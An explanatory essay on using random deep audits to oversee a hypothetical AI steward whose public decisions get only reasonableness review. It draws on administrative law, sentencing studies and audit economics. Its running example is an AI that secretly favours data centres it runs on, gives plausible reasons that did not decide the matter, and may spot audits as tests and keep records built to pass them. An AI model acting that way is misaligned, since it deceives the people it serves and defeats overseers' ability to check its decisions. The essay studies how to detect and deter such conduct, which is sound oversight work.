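# Random deep audits of an AI steward whose decisions are reviewed only for reasonableness

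## What problem are random deep audits meant to solve?

In a random deep audit, overseers pick one decision by lot from a much larger number and exhaustively re-examine its evidence, reasoning, alternatives and purpose. Tax authorities already choose some taxpayers for audit this way. The same idea could apply to an AI steward, an advanced AI system to which a government has given the job of balancing rights and interests in public decisions, such as how to divide a river between two regions or which of two neighbourhoods has to live with a new road. No such steward exists, so evidence about taxpayers, officials and present-day AI systems applies only by analogy.

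Suppose that a steward knows far more than its overseers and decides faster than they can read. They could not redo its work, so they would probably fall back on reasonableness review, checking only whether a decision lies within the range that a reasonable decision-maker could reach, not whether it is the best in that range. This range is called the margin. The worry is that a steward with an aim of its own could repeatedly serve that aim within the margin without ever having a decision overturned. A systematic tilt toward an aim nobody gave the steward is called a slant. Random deep audits are meant to deter slants without abandoning deference to the steward altogether.

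### Why courts stop at reasonableness

Courts have long had to review bodies that know more than they do. In 1947 the council of Wednesbury, an English town, let a cinema open on Sundays on condition that it admit no child under fifteen, even with a parent. The owners called the condition unreasonable and lost. In the Court of Appeal's *Associated Provincial Picture Houses Ltd v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947), Lord Greene accepted that a court may step in when a decision is "so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could ever have come to it", but he thought that proving this would take "something overwhelming". Some courts, he observed, might want no children in cinemas on Sundays at all, and others might want the reverse. Parliament had given the choice to the council, whose knowledge and experience fitted it for the job. (Bad faith and attention to irrelevant matters also count against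 a decision in English law, but those are questions of purpose.)

The European counterpart is the margin of appreciation, the latitude that the European Court of Human Rights leaves to national authorities. The court's *Handyside case* of 1976 concerned the publisher of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a handbook for teenagers with a frank section on sex. English courts had convicted him under the obscenity laws and ordered the seized copies destroyed. The European Court found, by thirteen votes to one, that this did not breach his freedom of expression. It reasoned that state authorities are in direct and continuous contact with their own countries and so are better placed than an international judge to say what the protection of morals requires there. Translations of the book circulated freely in most other member states, and a prosecution in Scotland had failed, but the court did not count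 either fact against the English decision. The margin was wide enough that a state could either ban the book or allow it.

In the United States, courts ask whether an agency's action was "arbitrary and capricious". In *Seven County v. Eagle County*, the US Supreme Court (2025) told judges not to micromanage an agency's choices about the scope and detail of an environmental impact statement, as long as those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". A year earlier, in *Loper Bright*, the court had ended deference to agencies on what a statute means. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reads *Seven County* as clarifying how far that ruling goes: when a statute gives an agency discretion, courts typically still defer to the agency on how it uses that discretion.

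These tests differ in strictness. The Strasbourg court requires "relevant and sufficient" reasons and examines both the aim of a measure and the need for it, which makes its test much stricter than Lord Greene's. But all of the tests allow a range of answers, for much the same reasons.

One reason to review decisions only for reasonableness is that the decision-maker knows more than the reviewer. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) recalls Justice John Paul Stevens's remark during the deliberations on *Chevron*, a dispute that involved a lot of emissions modelling: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The other reason is that review takes a lot of time and work. Caputo argues that as administration grew more technical, courts came to rely on records and stated reasons instead of judging the substance, and that when they do look at substance, they often ask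 whether a decision was plausible rather than whether it was correct. Even this lighter review is slow and laborious. Caputo's example is the American standard for fine particles in the air, where changing a single number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble.

### How a slant survives review

Suppose an AI steward divides a river's water between an eastern and a western region each season. Informed people disagree about the right split, and a reasonable decision-maker could defend any eastern share from 40 to 60 percent. The best share varies evenly across that range, depending on rainfall, crops and population, and averages 50 percent. An honest steward would follow these changes, but this one always gives the east 60 percent because it runs on data centres there and values their growth, which nobody asked it to do.

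A reviewer reads in one season's file that the eastern reservoirs are low, and in the next season's that eastern farmers have planted a crop that needs more water. Both statements are true, and a water authority should consider both. Sixty percent for the east is within the reasonable range, so the decision stands each time. Over a hundred allocations of equal size, the east gets ten whole allocations' worth of water more than an honest steward would have given it.

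A reviewer can't detect the slant from any single file, because in some seasons 60 is the best answer and an honest steward would also have picked it. Rejecting every 60 would mean rejecting some correct decisions too.

If the overseers instead narrowed the margin to shares from 48 to 52, the slant would shrink from ten points to two, but an honest steward would have to make a worse decision in the four seasons out of five when the best answer lies outside that band. The margin is wide because the overseers cannot tell where in it the best answer lies. Narrowing it would replace the steward's knowledge with their guess, which is the substitution Lord Greene refused to make.

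They could also compare the files, and a long run of 60s would look odd. Reasonableness review as courts practise it is poorly suited to this because courts review one case at a time. In *Handyside*, the publisher complained that far worse publications went unpunished, and the European Court of Human Rights replied that in principle it was not its function to compare different decisions by prosecutors and courts, even in apparently similar circumstances.

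### Should the same deference extend to AI?

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) makes the most direct proposal for applying these doctrines to AI. Agencies resemble advanced AI systems in that they know more than the legislatures and courts above them, and their preferences may drift from the purpose they were set up for. Caputo looks to administrative law for rules because it has long dealt with both problems. Caputo argues that delegation should be for limited purposes and under a guiding principle clear enough to check against. Some decisions, such as the thresholds for critical risks, may need to stay with humans or under their close instruction. An AI system should give reasons for its decisions and take account of public comments. Courts can check that an agency gave reasons and considered the whole record even when they cannot judge whether its answer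 was right, and overseers could do the same with an AI. One worked example, in which an AI company allocates scarce computing power among its users, is close to the water case. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary.

One of the borrowed rules, which applies directly to slants, requires agencies to give their true reasons for a decision and not make up plausible ones afterwards. The water steward breaks this rule every season, but the reviewer cannot tell because the reasons in the file are accurate, even though they did not decide the matter. Caputo hopes that interpretability research (which studies what goes on inside a model) and monitoring of a model's written-out reasoning could eventually give a fuller guarantee that the stated reasons are the true ones than anyone gets from human agencies. That guarantee would depend mainly on how well those methods work, and the doctrine itself would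 contribute little.

In the later article, Caputo describes a different arrangement called "deference to audit", in which courts would check that an agency had audited its AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to its expertise. The agencies remain human institutions that use AI, as American federal agencies did in some 3,600 reported applications by the latest inventory. Because these audits evaluate a system, agencies can reuse the results across many decisions, and Caputo therefore expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the number of decisions. A deep audit of one water allocation, by contrast, is no use for the next one. However, a system-level test covers only the faults that somebody thought to write into the standard, which might not include a preference for data centres.

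The strongest argument for deferring to a steward is that it makes better decisions. If it does, a less capable reviewer who overrules it will usually make things worse, and this becomes more likely as the steward becomes more capable. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) calls this defence from good outcomes the best case for AI governance. A well-known reply is that knowing better does not by itself confer a right to rule. Rost's own objection is more practical. Judging an institution by its outcomes requires an independent way to notice bad ones, and if the system is more capable than everyone around it, it may be the only party able to tell whether the chosen measures of success track anything worth having.

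Rost's test case is "bounded superintelligent authority", a system far more capable than any human institution, with a constitutionally limited mandate, overseen by human bodies that can override it and must periodically renew its authority. Rost proposes no implementation and asks only whether existing theories of governance could accommodate such a system. A central bank's reasoning may be opaque, but the bank still answers to a legislature that can see whether inflation is on target and can eventually replace the governor, so a weakness in one check leaves the others working. Rost argues that these checks would fail together for a radically superior system, because reading its reasons, questioning it and deciding when to sanction it all require the same ability to evaluate what it did.

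Even this analysis applies only to a system that at least tries to fulfil its mandate. Rost considers the governance question moot if the system pursues entirely independent objectives. The slanted steward falls somewhere between the two. It divides the water, stays within the law and mostly does its job, which makes it a more plausible failure than open defiance and probably a harder one to notice.

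Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, raises a similar worry based on the principal-agent problem in economics, which is the difficulty of getting someone to act for you when they know more than you do and have room for choice. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at superhuman speed and scale. Random deep audits are a form of monitoring and enforcement, so the doubt applies to them too. Sampling eases the problem of scale, since nobody has to keep up with every decision, but it doesn't help with decisions that people cannot interpret.

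### The discretion already present in AI training

The steward is imaginary, but a similar margin exists in how developers train AI systems now, and it can be measured. Annotators, who may be people or other models, mark the better of two responses, and developers train on those marks. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, define "alignment discretion" as the margin annotators have in deciding which response is better. To measure it, they took two public datasets of human preferences about safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and a list of 21 principles such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each pair of responses, they asked GPT-4o which one fit each principle better. A pair counted as a consensus if at least one principle favoured a response and none favoured the other. It counted as a conflict if principles favoured different responses, and as indifference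 if no principle favoured either.

Principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of response pairs. Somebody then has to choose which principle wins, and the list has no rule for this. More surprisingly, when the principles agreed on a response, human annotators still chose the other one in 28.9 percent of cases in the first dataset, and in 14 to 20 percent in the second, depending on whether the question was about safety, helpfulness or overall preference.

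Buyl and colleagues then worked out how each annotator ranked the principles when they conflicted, and calculated the share of pairs that a model and the human annotators ranked in opposite order. Reward models, which score outputs in place of human judges during training, differed from the humans on 14 to 21 percent of pairs after fine-tuning on the same data. Three general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, differed on 35 to 53 percent of pairs in the first dataset and 16 to 25 percent in the second.

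The study's exact figures may not be reliable. GPT-4o interpreted every principle, so its own rate of disagreement with the consensus, below 1 percent, mostly shows that it agrees with itself. Some of the apparent human disagreement with the consensus may come from GPT-4o misreading a principle. The study used only two datasets, and the models are old. An unusual ranking of principles is also not in itself a slant, since it could be an accident of training with no aim behind it. Still, the study is decent evidence that written principles leave real room for choice and that models do not reliably make those choices as people would.

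### The audit in numbers

Suppose the steward makes 10,000 decisions a year and its overseers have 10,000 hours to review them. If they divide the time evenly, each decision gets one hour, perhaps enough to confirm that a share of 60 lies between 40 and 60 and that the stated reasons are consistent. A deep audit takes 100 hours. Auditing every decision would take a million hours, a hundred times what the overseers have, so they audit 100 decisions chosen at random.

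The audit probability, p, is the chance that a given decision is audited, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1 percent. Audit depth, L, is the number of hours spent on one audit, here 100. Because the budget in hours happens to equal the number of decisions, p is 1/L, so doubling the depth halves the chance of an audit.

Detection power, q, is the chance that auditors who examine a slanted decision will recognise the slant. It depends on the audit's depth, and nobody knows its value for a steward. Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which people lack the tools to read, from incomprehensible reasoning, which they could not follow even with full access. More hours and better tools may raise q if the steward's reasoning is opaque, but if it is incomprehensible, q could stay near zero at any depth the overseers can manage.

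The penalty, S, is what the steward loses, by its own valuation, when an audit finds a slant. A fine is therefore no penalty to a steward that places no value on money, but losing control of the river might be a large one if its goal is for the data centres to grow.

An audit catches a given slanted decision with probability p × q. If q is one half, that is one chance in 200. A steward that slanted all 10,000 of its decisions could expect auditors to catch about 50 and miss the other 9,950, so the scheme is almost useless for correcting bad decisions. Its value has to come from its effect on the decisions nobody audits, which depends on whether a small chance of losing S matters more to the steward than what it gains by slanting.

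## What counts as a violation when every decision is defensible?

The calculation of p × q assumes that auditors know what counts as a violation. A tax auditor looks for a return that reports less than the taxpayer earned. An auditor of the water steward has no equivalent of true income to check a decision against. Any eastern share from 40 to 60 percent is defensible, so an auditor who reports a slant must mean something other than that the share is outside that range.

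The auditor could use "violation" to mean that a better share existed, that the steward chose the share for a purpose nobody gave it, or that the steward did not actually choose the share for the reasons in the file. Courts have applied all three standards to human officials.

### The decision was not the best one

In correctness review, a court works out the right answer for itself and replaces the official's answer if the two differ. Canadian law distinguishes this unusually clearly from reasonableness review. The leading case, *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), arose after an official cancelled the citizenship certificate of Alexander Vavilov, the Toronto-born son of undercover Russian spies. The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada made reasonableness the normal standard. The Law Times digest *Rule of law requires correctness standard for constitutional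 questions* lists questions that courts must still answer for themselves: constitutional questions, general questions of law of central importance to the legal system, and disputes over the boundary between two administrative bodies' powers.

These are all questions of law, and none of them resembles how much water to give a region. For everything else, judges look at the reasoning and outcome of the decision that the official actually made, and ask whether it is justified, transparent and intelligible in light of the facts and the law. (Vavilov won anyway, because the official's reading of the citizenship statute failed even this test.)

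In practice, the two kinds of review can become similar. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language brief, two judges thought the majority had left courts too much room to substitute their own decisions for those of experts. Mondaq's *Reasonableness prevails but its starting to look like correctness*, an article on the court's later *Mason* decision, points out that sometimes only one outcome is reasonable. A deep audit of such a decision would be much like a tax audit.

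Auditors can't reliably tell what the best share is, so correctness is a poor standard for judging the water steward. If they could, they would almost always catch a steward that always gives the east 60 percent, because that is more than two points off in nine seasons out of ten. But suppose they arrive at 50 percent after a hundred hours of work, and the steward said 56. Either could be wrong, and the government appointed the steward because it is usually the better judge. Correctness is also the wrong thing to measure, because an honest steward that misreads a rainfall forecast would fail, while a slanted one would pass whenever the best share happened to be 60 percent.

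### The decision served an improper purpose

In French administrative law, an official who uses a lawful power for a purpose other than the one it exists for commits a *détournement de pouvoir*, or misuse of power. The classic example dates from 1875. France had recently made matches a state monopoly, and a prefect used his powers over dangerous premises to close a match factory owned by a Monsieur Pariset. The order was easy to defend because match factories are dangerous, but its real purpose was to spare the treasury the cost of compensating the owner. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the order.

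Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets a similar rule for states, which may restrict rights only for the purposes the Convention allows. LawEuro's *Other Convention provisions / Overview of the Case-law of the ECHR 2017* compares it to the administrative lawyer's "misuse of power". The leading case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), about a former prime minister and opposition leader whom the Georgian authorities held in detention before his trial. As 1TV's *Strasbourg Court releases decision over former Georgian PM Vano Merabishvili* reported, the court accepted his account that officials had secretly taken him from his cell and questioned him late at night. It concluded that the authorities had at first detained him mainly to investigate offences they reasonably suspected him of. The detention became a violation later, when their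 main purpose was to get information about the death of a previous prime minister and about a former president's bank accounts.

Officials often have several purposes at once, and *Merabishvili v Georgia* set a new test for such cases. The court asks which purpose was predominant, looking at all the circumstances as they develop over time (Strasbourg Observers, 2017). In a joint partly dissenting opinion, eight judges, including Raimondi and Spano, were uneasy about where this might lead. They argued that Article 18 should apply only in the most serious cases, and only with adequate proof that the improper purpose was predominant.

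A test of predominant purpose would probably clear the water steward. Suppose the best share for the east is 55 percent one season and the steward gives it 60. Rainfall, crops and population explain 55 of those points and the data centres only five, so the steward's main purpose was still to divide the water well. Lawyers also use a stricter test, the but-for test, under which the purpose matters if the decision would have been different without it. Here the east's share would have been five points lower. The but-for test suits the overseers better because those five points are what they want to prevent.

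Proof is harder, because a steward that merely prefers a higher number may leave no specific event to prove, whereas Merabishvili could point to an interrogation on a particular night.

### The stated reasons did not produce the decision

Auditors can sometimes show that a stated reason is false without discovering the true one. The US Supreme Court did this in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The court held that the evidence allowed him to make that choice. But internal documents showed that he had set out to add the question soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The majority concluded that the voting-rights explanation was contrived and sent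 the decision back, without ruling on what the real reason was.

This is the most promising precedent for auditing a steward, because the decision was within the margin and still failed. As a definition of a violation, though, it covers both too much and too little. People often settle on an answer first and find reasons for it afterwards, and AI systems can do something similar. Caputo warns that a language model denying someone a benefit may cite factors that did not decide the matter, or evidence that is not in the record. Such an explanation is a fault, but it may not serve any aim.

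Conversely, suppose the steward really does set the share at 60 percent because reservoirs are low, but gives low reservoirs more weight when they are in the east. Its stated reasons did produce the decision, but it weighed them in a biased way.

The but-for test avoids both problems and is the most useful one for a deep audit. Under this test, a decision is a violation if an aim nobody gave the steward changed its answer. Auditors must then treat a contrived reason or an unusual number as evidence of a violation and weigh it with everything else they find.

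### A deep audit, step by step

Suppose the auditors draw a season in which the steward gave the east 60 percent, citing low eastern reservoirs.

The auditors begin by rechecking the evidence against the reservoir gauges and crop surveys instead of relying on the steward's file, because deference on facts gives a decision-maker an opportunity to shape them. Using a formal model, Shahshahani showed that trial courts whose findings of fact receive deference on appeal do not always report facts truthfully, since the findings help them reach the outcome they prefer. Omissions matter as much as errors, so the auditors also check what the file leaves out. They might find that every figure is accurate but that the western orchards, which are also short of water, get a single line. Rechecking can expose a false or lopsided record, though an omission may be an oversight, and it can't show that the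 steward weighed an accurate record unfairly.

Next, an independent panel of five experts decides the case blind. Each expert receives the corrected evidence without the steward's answer or reasons, and names a share for the east. The panel has to be blind because, as Caputo notes, people tend to defer to a computer's recommendation even when their job is to check it. Say the experts choose 47, 50, 52, 55 and 59. These answers show how unusual the steward's 60 is, but they don't explain the difference. The steward may have noticed something that all five experts missed.

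The choice of experts matters too. *Left, Right, and Center* (Spitzer and Talley, 2011) reviews research on American appeal courts, where Democratic appointees are more likely than Republican ones to uphold liberal decisions and panels with members from both parties tend to decide more moderately. In one study of 170 cases, panels from a single party deferred to an agency of the opposite politics 33 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for mixed panels. In Spitzer and Talley's own model, this happens because a lone member who disagrees with the others has the most reason to look for information that they would not seek. Other researchers found no sign of the pattern in cases on abortion or capital punishment. Still, the river panel should include people from both regions. If they answer separately before they discuss the case, the auditors can see how far their opinions differ and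 still benefit from the extra research.

The auditors then swap the identities of those who gain and those who lose, and have the steward decide again. This is easier with an AI system than with an official, who would remember the first case. But someone must have kept the exact version of the steward that made the decision, which is one use for the change log that Caputo wants agencies to keep for their AI systems.

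The obvious swap exchanges east and west throughout the file, so that the western reservoirs are now the low ones. This would catch a steward that favoured the east for its own sake, because it would find some reason to keep giving the east a high share. This steward favours data centres, so if the auditors move those west with everything else, it will give the west 60 percent, as a consistent steward would, and pass. To catch it, they have to move only the data centres and leave the reservoirs, crops and population where they were. An honest steward would then change its answer only slightly, to account for the data centres' cooling water, while this one would cut the east's share from 60 percent to 40.

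A swap comes closest to testing the but-for question directly, but only for the features auditors think to swap. It can also show that a feature made a difference without showing why. In a formal model by Hubert, unbiased trial judges still make systematically biased judgments because they anticipate which litigants will appeal. An honest steward might similarly favour a region that sues over every loss, if lawsuits delay the water for everyone. A steward that recognises an altered file as a test may also decide it differently from a real one.

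Finally, the auditors compare the stated reasons with the record of how the steward decided, including its drafts, searches and calculations. They might find that it first calculated 54 percent from the reservoirs, crops and population, then searched for more arguments in the east's favour until it reached 60. Such a record would be equivalent to the documents in the census case. The auditors can also test the stated factors against the system's behaviour in similar cases, as Caputo suggests. If low eastern reservoirs justify 60 percent, low western reservoirs in another season should have reduced the eastern share.

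An explanation that doesn't match the record is unreliable, though the steward may have been careless rather than trying to hide something. A match is only weak evidence of honesty, because a steward that expects audits can keep a record that supports its explanations. The record may also omit much of what happened inside the model, and auditors would miss this unless they could inspect the model directly.

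### How far apart honest decision-makers can be

The steward's 60 was higher than all five of the panel's answers, which looks suspicious. How suspicious it is depends on how much honest people disagree about the same file, and in at least one field they disagree a lot.

In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974), fifty federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont received thirty presentence reports, the background files a judge reads before sentencing, and chose a sentence on paper for each. The reports arrived five a week. The first twenty were real reports with names and dates changed, from cases that probation officers had picked because they would not seem odd to a judge. Judges skipped any file if they had sentenced the real defendant. Federal judges then had very wide discretion over sentences, so most of their answers were within the law, much as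 any share from 40 to 60 is within the steward's margin.

In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison. Leaving out the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each case reduced that number only to 12. In a case about stolen securities, sentences ran from a year's probation to three years in prison. In a case from the extortion and racketeering category, they ran from three years to twenty. At least 12 of the 45 usable sentences in that case were for 15 years or more, and at least 12 were for eight years or less. If the official and the auditor had been two of those judges chosen at random, then about one time in seven, one would have given 15 years or more and the other eight years or less.

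Neither experience nor talking to each other seemed to make the judges agree more. Judges in Brooklyn's federal district routinely consulted two colleagues before sentencing, but they still disagreed widely when they worked through the files alone.

The judges knew that no real person would go to prison, so they may have taken less care than usual. Partridge and Eldridge thought this exaggerated the disagreement only slightly, if at all, because long-serving judges disagreed about as much in the most familiar types of case. They also thought using identical files probably hid some disagreement, because in real life different probation officers would have described the same defendant differently. However, the twenty cases were not a random sample. Sentencing may also be unusually divisive because judges disagree about what punishment is for, so experts on reservoirs might disagree less.

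Later studies also suggest that the amount of disagreement varies. Anderson, Kling and Stith's *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* put the expected difference between two typical federal judges' average sentences at about 17 percent, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87, just before national guidelines limited their discretion. This is much smaller than the gaps in single cases, probably partly because differences tend to cancel out in an average. Partridge and Eldridge had found that almost every judge was relatively harsh in some cases and lenient in others. TRAC's *The Impact of the Identity of the Judge on Sentencing* (2021) found that judges' sentences differed widely in some federal courthouses and largely agreed in others. Overseers of a steward would need to measure honest disagreement for each kind of decision.

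A panel can easily produce a false finding, which is a report of a slant in an honest decision. Suppose auditors report a slant whenever the steward's answer is higher or lower than every answer on the panel. If the steward is honest and its judgment varies as the panellists' does, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With five panellists there are six answers, so the steward's has a two in six chance of being the highest or lowest, and the auditors would report a slant in a third of honest decisions.

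With n panellists, the false-finding rate is 2/(n + 1), so reducing it to 5 percent takes 39 panellists. In a 100-hour audit, each would have about two and a half hours, even if the auditors did nothing else. A panel that large would also often include someone who chose 60, as the slanted steward did, so the steward would pass. A panel's disagreement with the steward therefore justifies a closer look at the swap and the record, but not a penalty on its own.

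The sentencing study also illustrates why swaps may work better on an AI steward than on people. Each of its last ten files came in two versions. In one file, the defendant had pleaded guilty in one version and gone to trial in the other. Half of the judges got each version, so any effect of the change was mixed up with differences between the two groups. In general, the groups had to differ by about 40 percentage points before the researchers could rule out chance. A steward can decide both versions itself, as many times as the auditors like, which removes differences between the judges from the comparison.

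### Auditing the system as well as the decision

Since a verdict on one decision can be uncertain, overseers might prefer to judge the steward as a whole, as courts would judge agencies' AI tools under Caputo's "deference to audit". To earn that deference, an agency would document what a system is for, how well it works for different groups, how testers tried to make it fail and how it has changed since. The agency would also need independent confirmation that it had met the auditing standards. Courts would then presume that the technical parts of the agency's decisions were reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed, but not by simply asserting that AI is untrustworthy.

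Caputo prefers requiring tests to asking the agency to explain each AI-assisted decision, because a good explanation proves only that the agency can come up with a plausible account. Requiring tests also makes a violation much easier to establish, because there is a record of whether the agency ran them but not of a decision's purpose.

Deep audits could suggest tests that nobody thought to include in the standard. If auditors discover that the steward's answer depends on where the data centres are, testers can add a swap of those locations to the standard tests and run it on thousands of invented rivers. That kind of specific flaw would also defeat the presumption in court.

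Either kind of audit depends on who carries it out. Caputo wants outside auditors as well as an agency's own, because internal auditors may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they review. Caputo also suggests randomly checking officials who are supposed to review an AI system's recommendations, to find those who approve them faster than anyone could read them. Members of a blind panel might need similar checks.

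### Looking for mistakes or looking for bias

What auditors are looking for also affects which decisions they should examine. In *Judicial Auditing*, Spitzer and Talley (2000) modelled higher courts that check lower ones because the lower court may be imprecise or ideologically biased. A higher court worried about imprecision tends to review and reverse decisions whichever way they went, while one worried about bias varies its scrutiny with what the lower court decided.

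Overseers who fear that the water steward misreads its data have as much reason to audit a decision that gives the east 42 percent as one that gives it 58. If they suspect it of favouring the east, they would do better to audit the high shares, because a steward with that preference would give the east as little as 42 percent only if the evidence for the west was strong. They could also make fewer false findings by counting only shares above the panel's range as violations. If they still chose decisions at random, an honest steward compared with five panellists would then fail one audit in six instead of one in three.

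All of this depends on knowing which way the steward leans. American appeal judges can often guess a lower-court judge's leanings from the party of the appointing president. To guess the steward's, the river's overseers would already have to know about the data centres. An aim nobody suspects could favour either region, or one in wet years and the other in dry ones.

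## Why pick the decisions to audit at random?

If nobody suspects what a steward's aim is, nobody knows which of its decisions to audit, and choosing at random at least gives every decision some chance of being audited. Economists came to random audits for a different reason, to save money. They began with a problem known as costly state verification, in which one party knows a fact and the other can check it only at a cost. For example, a taxpayer knows her income, and the tax office can find it out by sending an inspector. Inspecting everyone would cost too much and inspecting nobody would encourage everyone to lie, so the office needs some way of choosing whom to inspect.

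### Audits by a fixed rule

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) wanted to explain why many contracts ignore information that ought to matter. A company that issues a bond owes the same sum whether its project goes well or badly, even though its owners might prefer to pay more in good years and less in bad ones. In Townsend's model, only the company learns what the project earned. An audit would establish the figure without error, but it costs money, so the company and its investor agree in advance which outcomes call for an audit and how much the company pays in each case.

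Without an audit, the payment has to be a fixed sum, because if it depended on earnings, the company would report whatever figure made the payment smallest. The company will ask for an audit only when it would then pay less than that sum, even counting the cost of the audit. Townsend showed, under some further assumptions, that the best rule of this kind is to audit every outcome below a cut-off and none above it. Ordinary debt works roughly this way. A company either pays what it owes or declares bankruptcy and opens its books. Insurance with a deductible is similar, since customers bear small losses themselves and have to prove large ones.

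Townsend went on to show that adding chance to this rule can improve it. Suppose that earnings are either high or low, and that every report of low earnings leads to an audit. A company that reported high earnings as low would be certain to lose everything, so it clearly prefers to tell the truth, and it still would if the audit were slightly less than certain. The two sides could therefore decide at random whether to audit each report of low earnings, which would save some of the cost of auditing without tempting anyone to lie. Townsend called this "a major criticism" of his rule.

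### Why a chance of an audit is enough

The lowest audit probability that still deters lying is easy to work out when there are only two types of people to tell apart. Suppose some farming districts have low reservoirs and others have full ones, and a water authority gives extra water to those that report low reservoirs. A district with full reservoirs gains G by lying. If an inspector catches it, it loses F, which includes the extra water and anything else it forfeits. If the authority inspects each report of low reservoirs with probability p, the district gains G − pF on average by lying and nothing by telling the truth. Lying therefore doesn't pay as long as p is at least G/F.

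If G is 1 and F is 4, inspecting a quarter of the reports is enough. When 1,000 districts truthfully report low reservoirs, the authority makes about 250 visits instead of 1,000. The other 750 visits would not have deterred anyone else. Any penalty larger than the gain lets the authority skip some visits.

At exactly one quarter, though, lying and honesty pay equally well, so nothing stops a district from lying. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, show how much this can matter. In one of their examples, half of the applicants to a programme qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2, and anyone caught falsely claiming the larger payment loses 4. Where applicants could behave in several ways, the three researchers assume that they settle on the one that is worst for the authority. At an audit chance of exactly one quarter, everyone might then claim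 the larger payment, which gives the authority a result worth 0.25 on the paper's scale. With a chance just above one quarter, everyone is honest and the result is worth nearly 1.875. The authority should therefore audit slightly more than G/F. (No chance is exactly the best one, because the authority could always go a little closer to one quarter.)

Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, worked out the general case for any number of wealth levels. For each amount of wealth that someone might report, a tax collector chooses a tax, a chance of an audit and a payment to take after the audit, but can never take more than the person owns. Border and Sobel found that the chance of an audit should fall as reported wealth rises, and that the highest reports need no audit because nobody gains by pretending to be rich. In general, some reports should be audited with a probability strictly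 between zero and one. In their example with three wealth levels, the best scheme is to audit three in five of the lowest reports, one in five of the middle ones and none of the highest.

Border and Sobel's taxpayers care only about their average income. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png, working at about the same time, studied people who dislike risk and also found that random audits were generally cheaper than certain ones. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, reworked Border and Sobel's model and found that a fixed rule is efficient only if the collector wants the revenue of a plain debt, meaning a set sum from everyone who can afford it and everything from everyone who can't. Any other efficient scheme involves some random audits.

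### How a steward differs from a taxpayer

All of these results concern a report that is either true or false, but the water steward's choice of a share is neither. Overseers could require the steward to declare, with each decision, every consideration that changed its answer, which would give them a claim to check. A steward that gave the east five extra points because of the data centres would then have to admit it or lie. This would make the problem more like auditing tax returns, although what changed a steward's answer is much harder to verify than someone's income.

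Townsend, Border and Sobel also assume that an audit always reveals the truth. A deep audit can miss a slant, so overseers need to audit with a higher probability. It can also produce a false finding, which makes honesty less attractive because an honest steward might be penalized too.

The authority in the two-type example also knows G. A tax office can estimate what a false return would save, but overseers have no comparable way to learn how much a steward values growth in data centres. Das and colleagues have a method for an authority that doesn't know how many applicants truly qualify for each payment. It tries different audit rates over many rounds, and its average shortfall against the best fixed rates shrinks toward zero, but the authority still has to know the payments and penalties. Overseers who don't know what the steward stands to gain would have to audit more than they think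 necessary, and they might still audit too little.

### Free up to a limit, audited beyond it

A steward and its overseers probably agree about much more than a taxpayer and a tax authority do. A taxpayer always wants to pay less, whatever her income, but a steward and its overseers may both want the east to get more water when its reservoirs are low, and disagree only about how much.

Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2016) studies this kind of partial disagreement. The agent knows more than the principal who gave it the job, and leans toward spending too much, as a division manager might. The principal can't use fines or bonuses, but can restrict the agent's choices and pay for an audit that reveals the right amount to spend. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is what they call a "threshold with an escape clause". The agent can spend anything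 up to a limit without asking. To spend more, it must request an audit and then spend the amount the audit shows to be right. Germany's fiscal rules have such a clause, which lets the government exceed its deficit limit in natural disasters and unusual emergencies if parliament approves.

Suppose a milder water steward wants to give the east two points more than the best share, and its overseers set the limit at 55 percent. As before, the best share varies evenly from 40 to 60. In the 65 percent of seasons when the best share is below 53, the steward takes its two extra points and nobody checks. In the 10 percent when it is between 53 and 55, the steward takes 55. When the best share is higher than 55, the steward asks for an audit, because the exact best share is closer to what it wants than 55 is.

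The rule therefore removes the slant above the limit and leaves most of it below. The original steward, which always aims for 60, would give the east 55 whenever the best share was lower, even in a season when the east should have had 41. But the rule doesn't force bad decisions on an honest steward, as narrowing the margin would, because the steward could ask for an audit and give the east 58.

The limit works because anyone can see when a share is above 55 and an audit is due. Within the margin, a share of 54 looks the same whether or not the steward slanted the decision, so overseers need another way to choose what to audit. If they choose at random, any decision could be audited, but a good audit would count against only the slanted ones.

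Relying on the limit alone would also require too many audits. With the limit at 55, a quarter of decisions would exceed it and need an audit. The overseers in the earlier example could do only 100 deep audits for 10,000 decisions, so they would have to raise the limit to 59.8, which only one percent of decisions would exceed. A limit that high would restrict almost nothing. They would also need to know that the steward favours the east, or else set a second limit at the other end.

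Halac and Yared show that auditing every decision is never best in their model, however cheap audits become, because a tight spending limit already restrains the agents who have the least need to spend. But they mainly study audits that either happen for certain or don't happen at all, so they don't establish the best way to combine a limit with random audits of spending below it.

When audits are more expensive, they find that it can be better to audit only requests in the middle of the range and approve the highest ones without an audit. This works only if the principal promises to allow amounts that will look wasteful when the time comes. If the principal can't keep such promises, the limit with an escape clause is again the best way to use audits.

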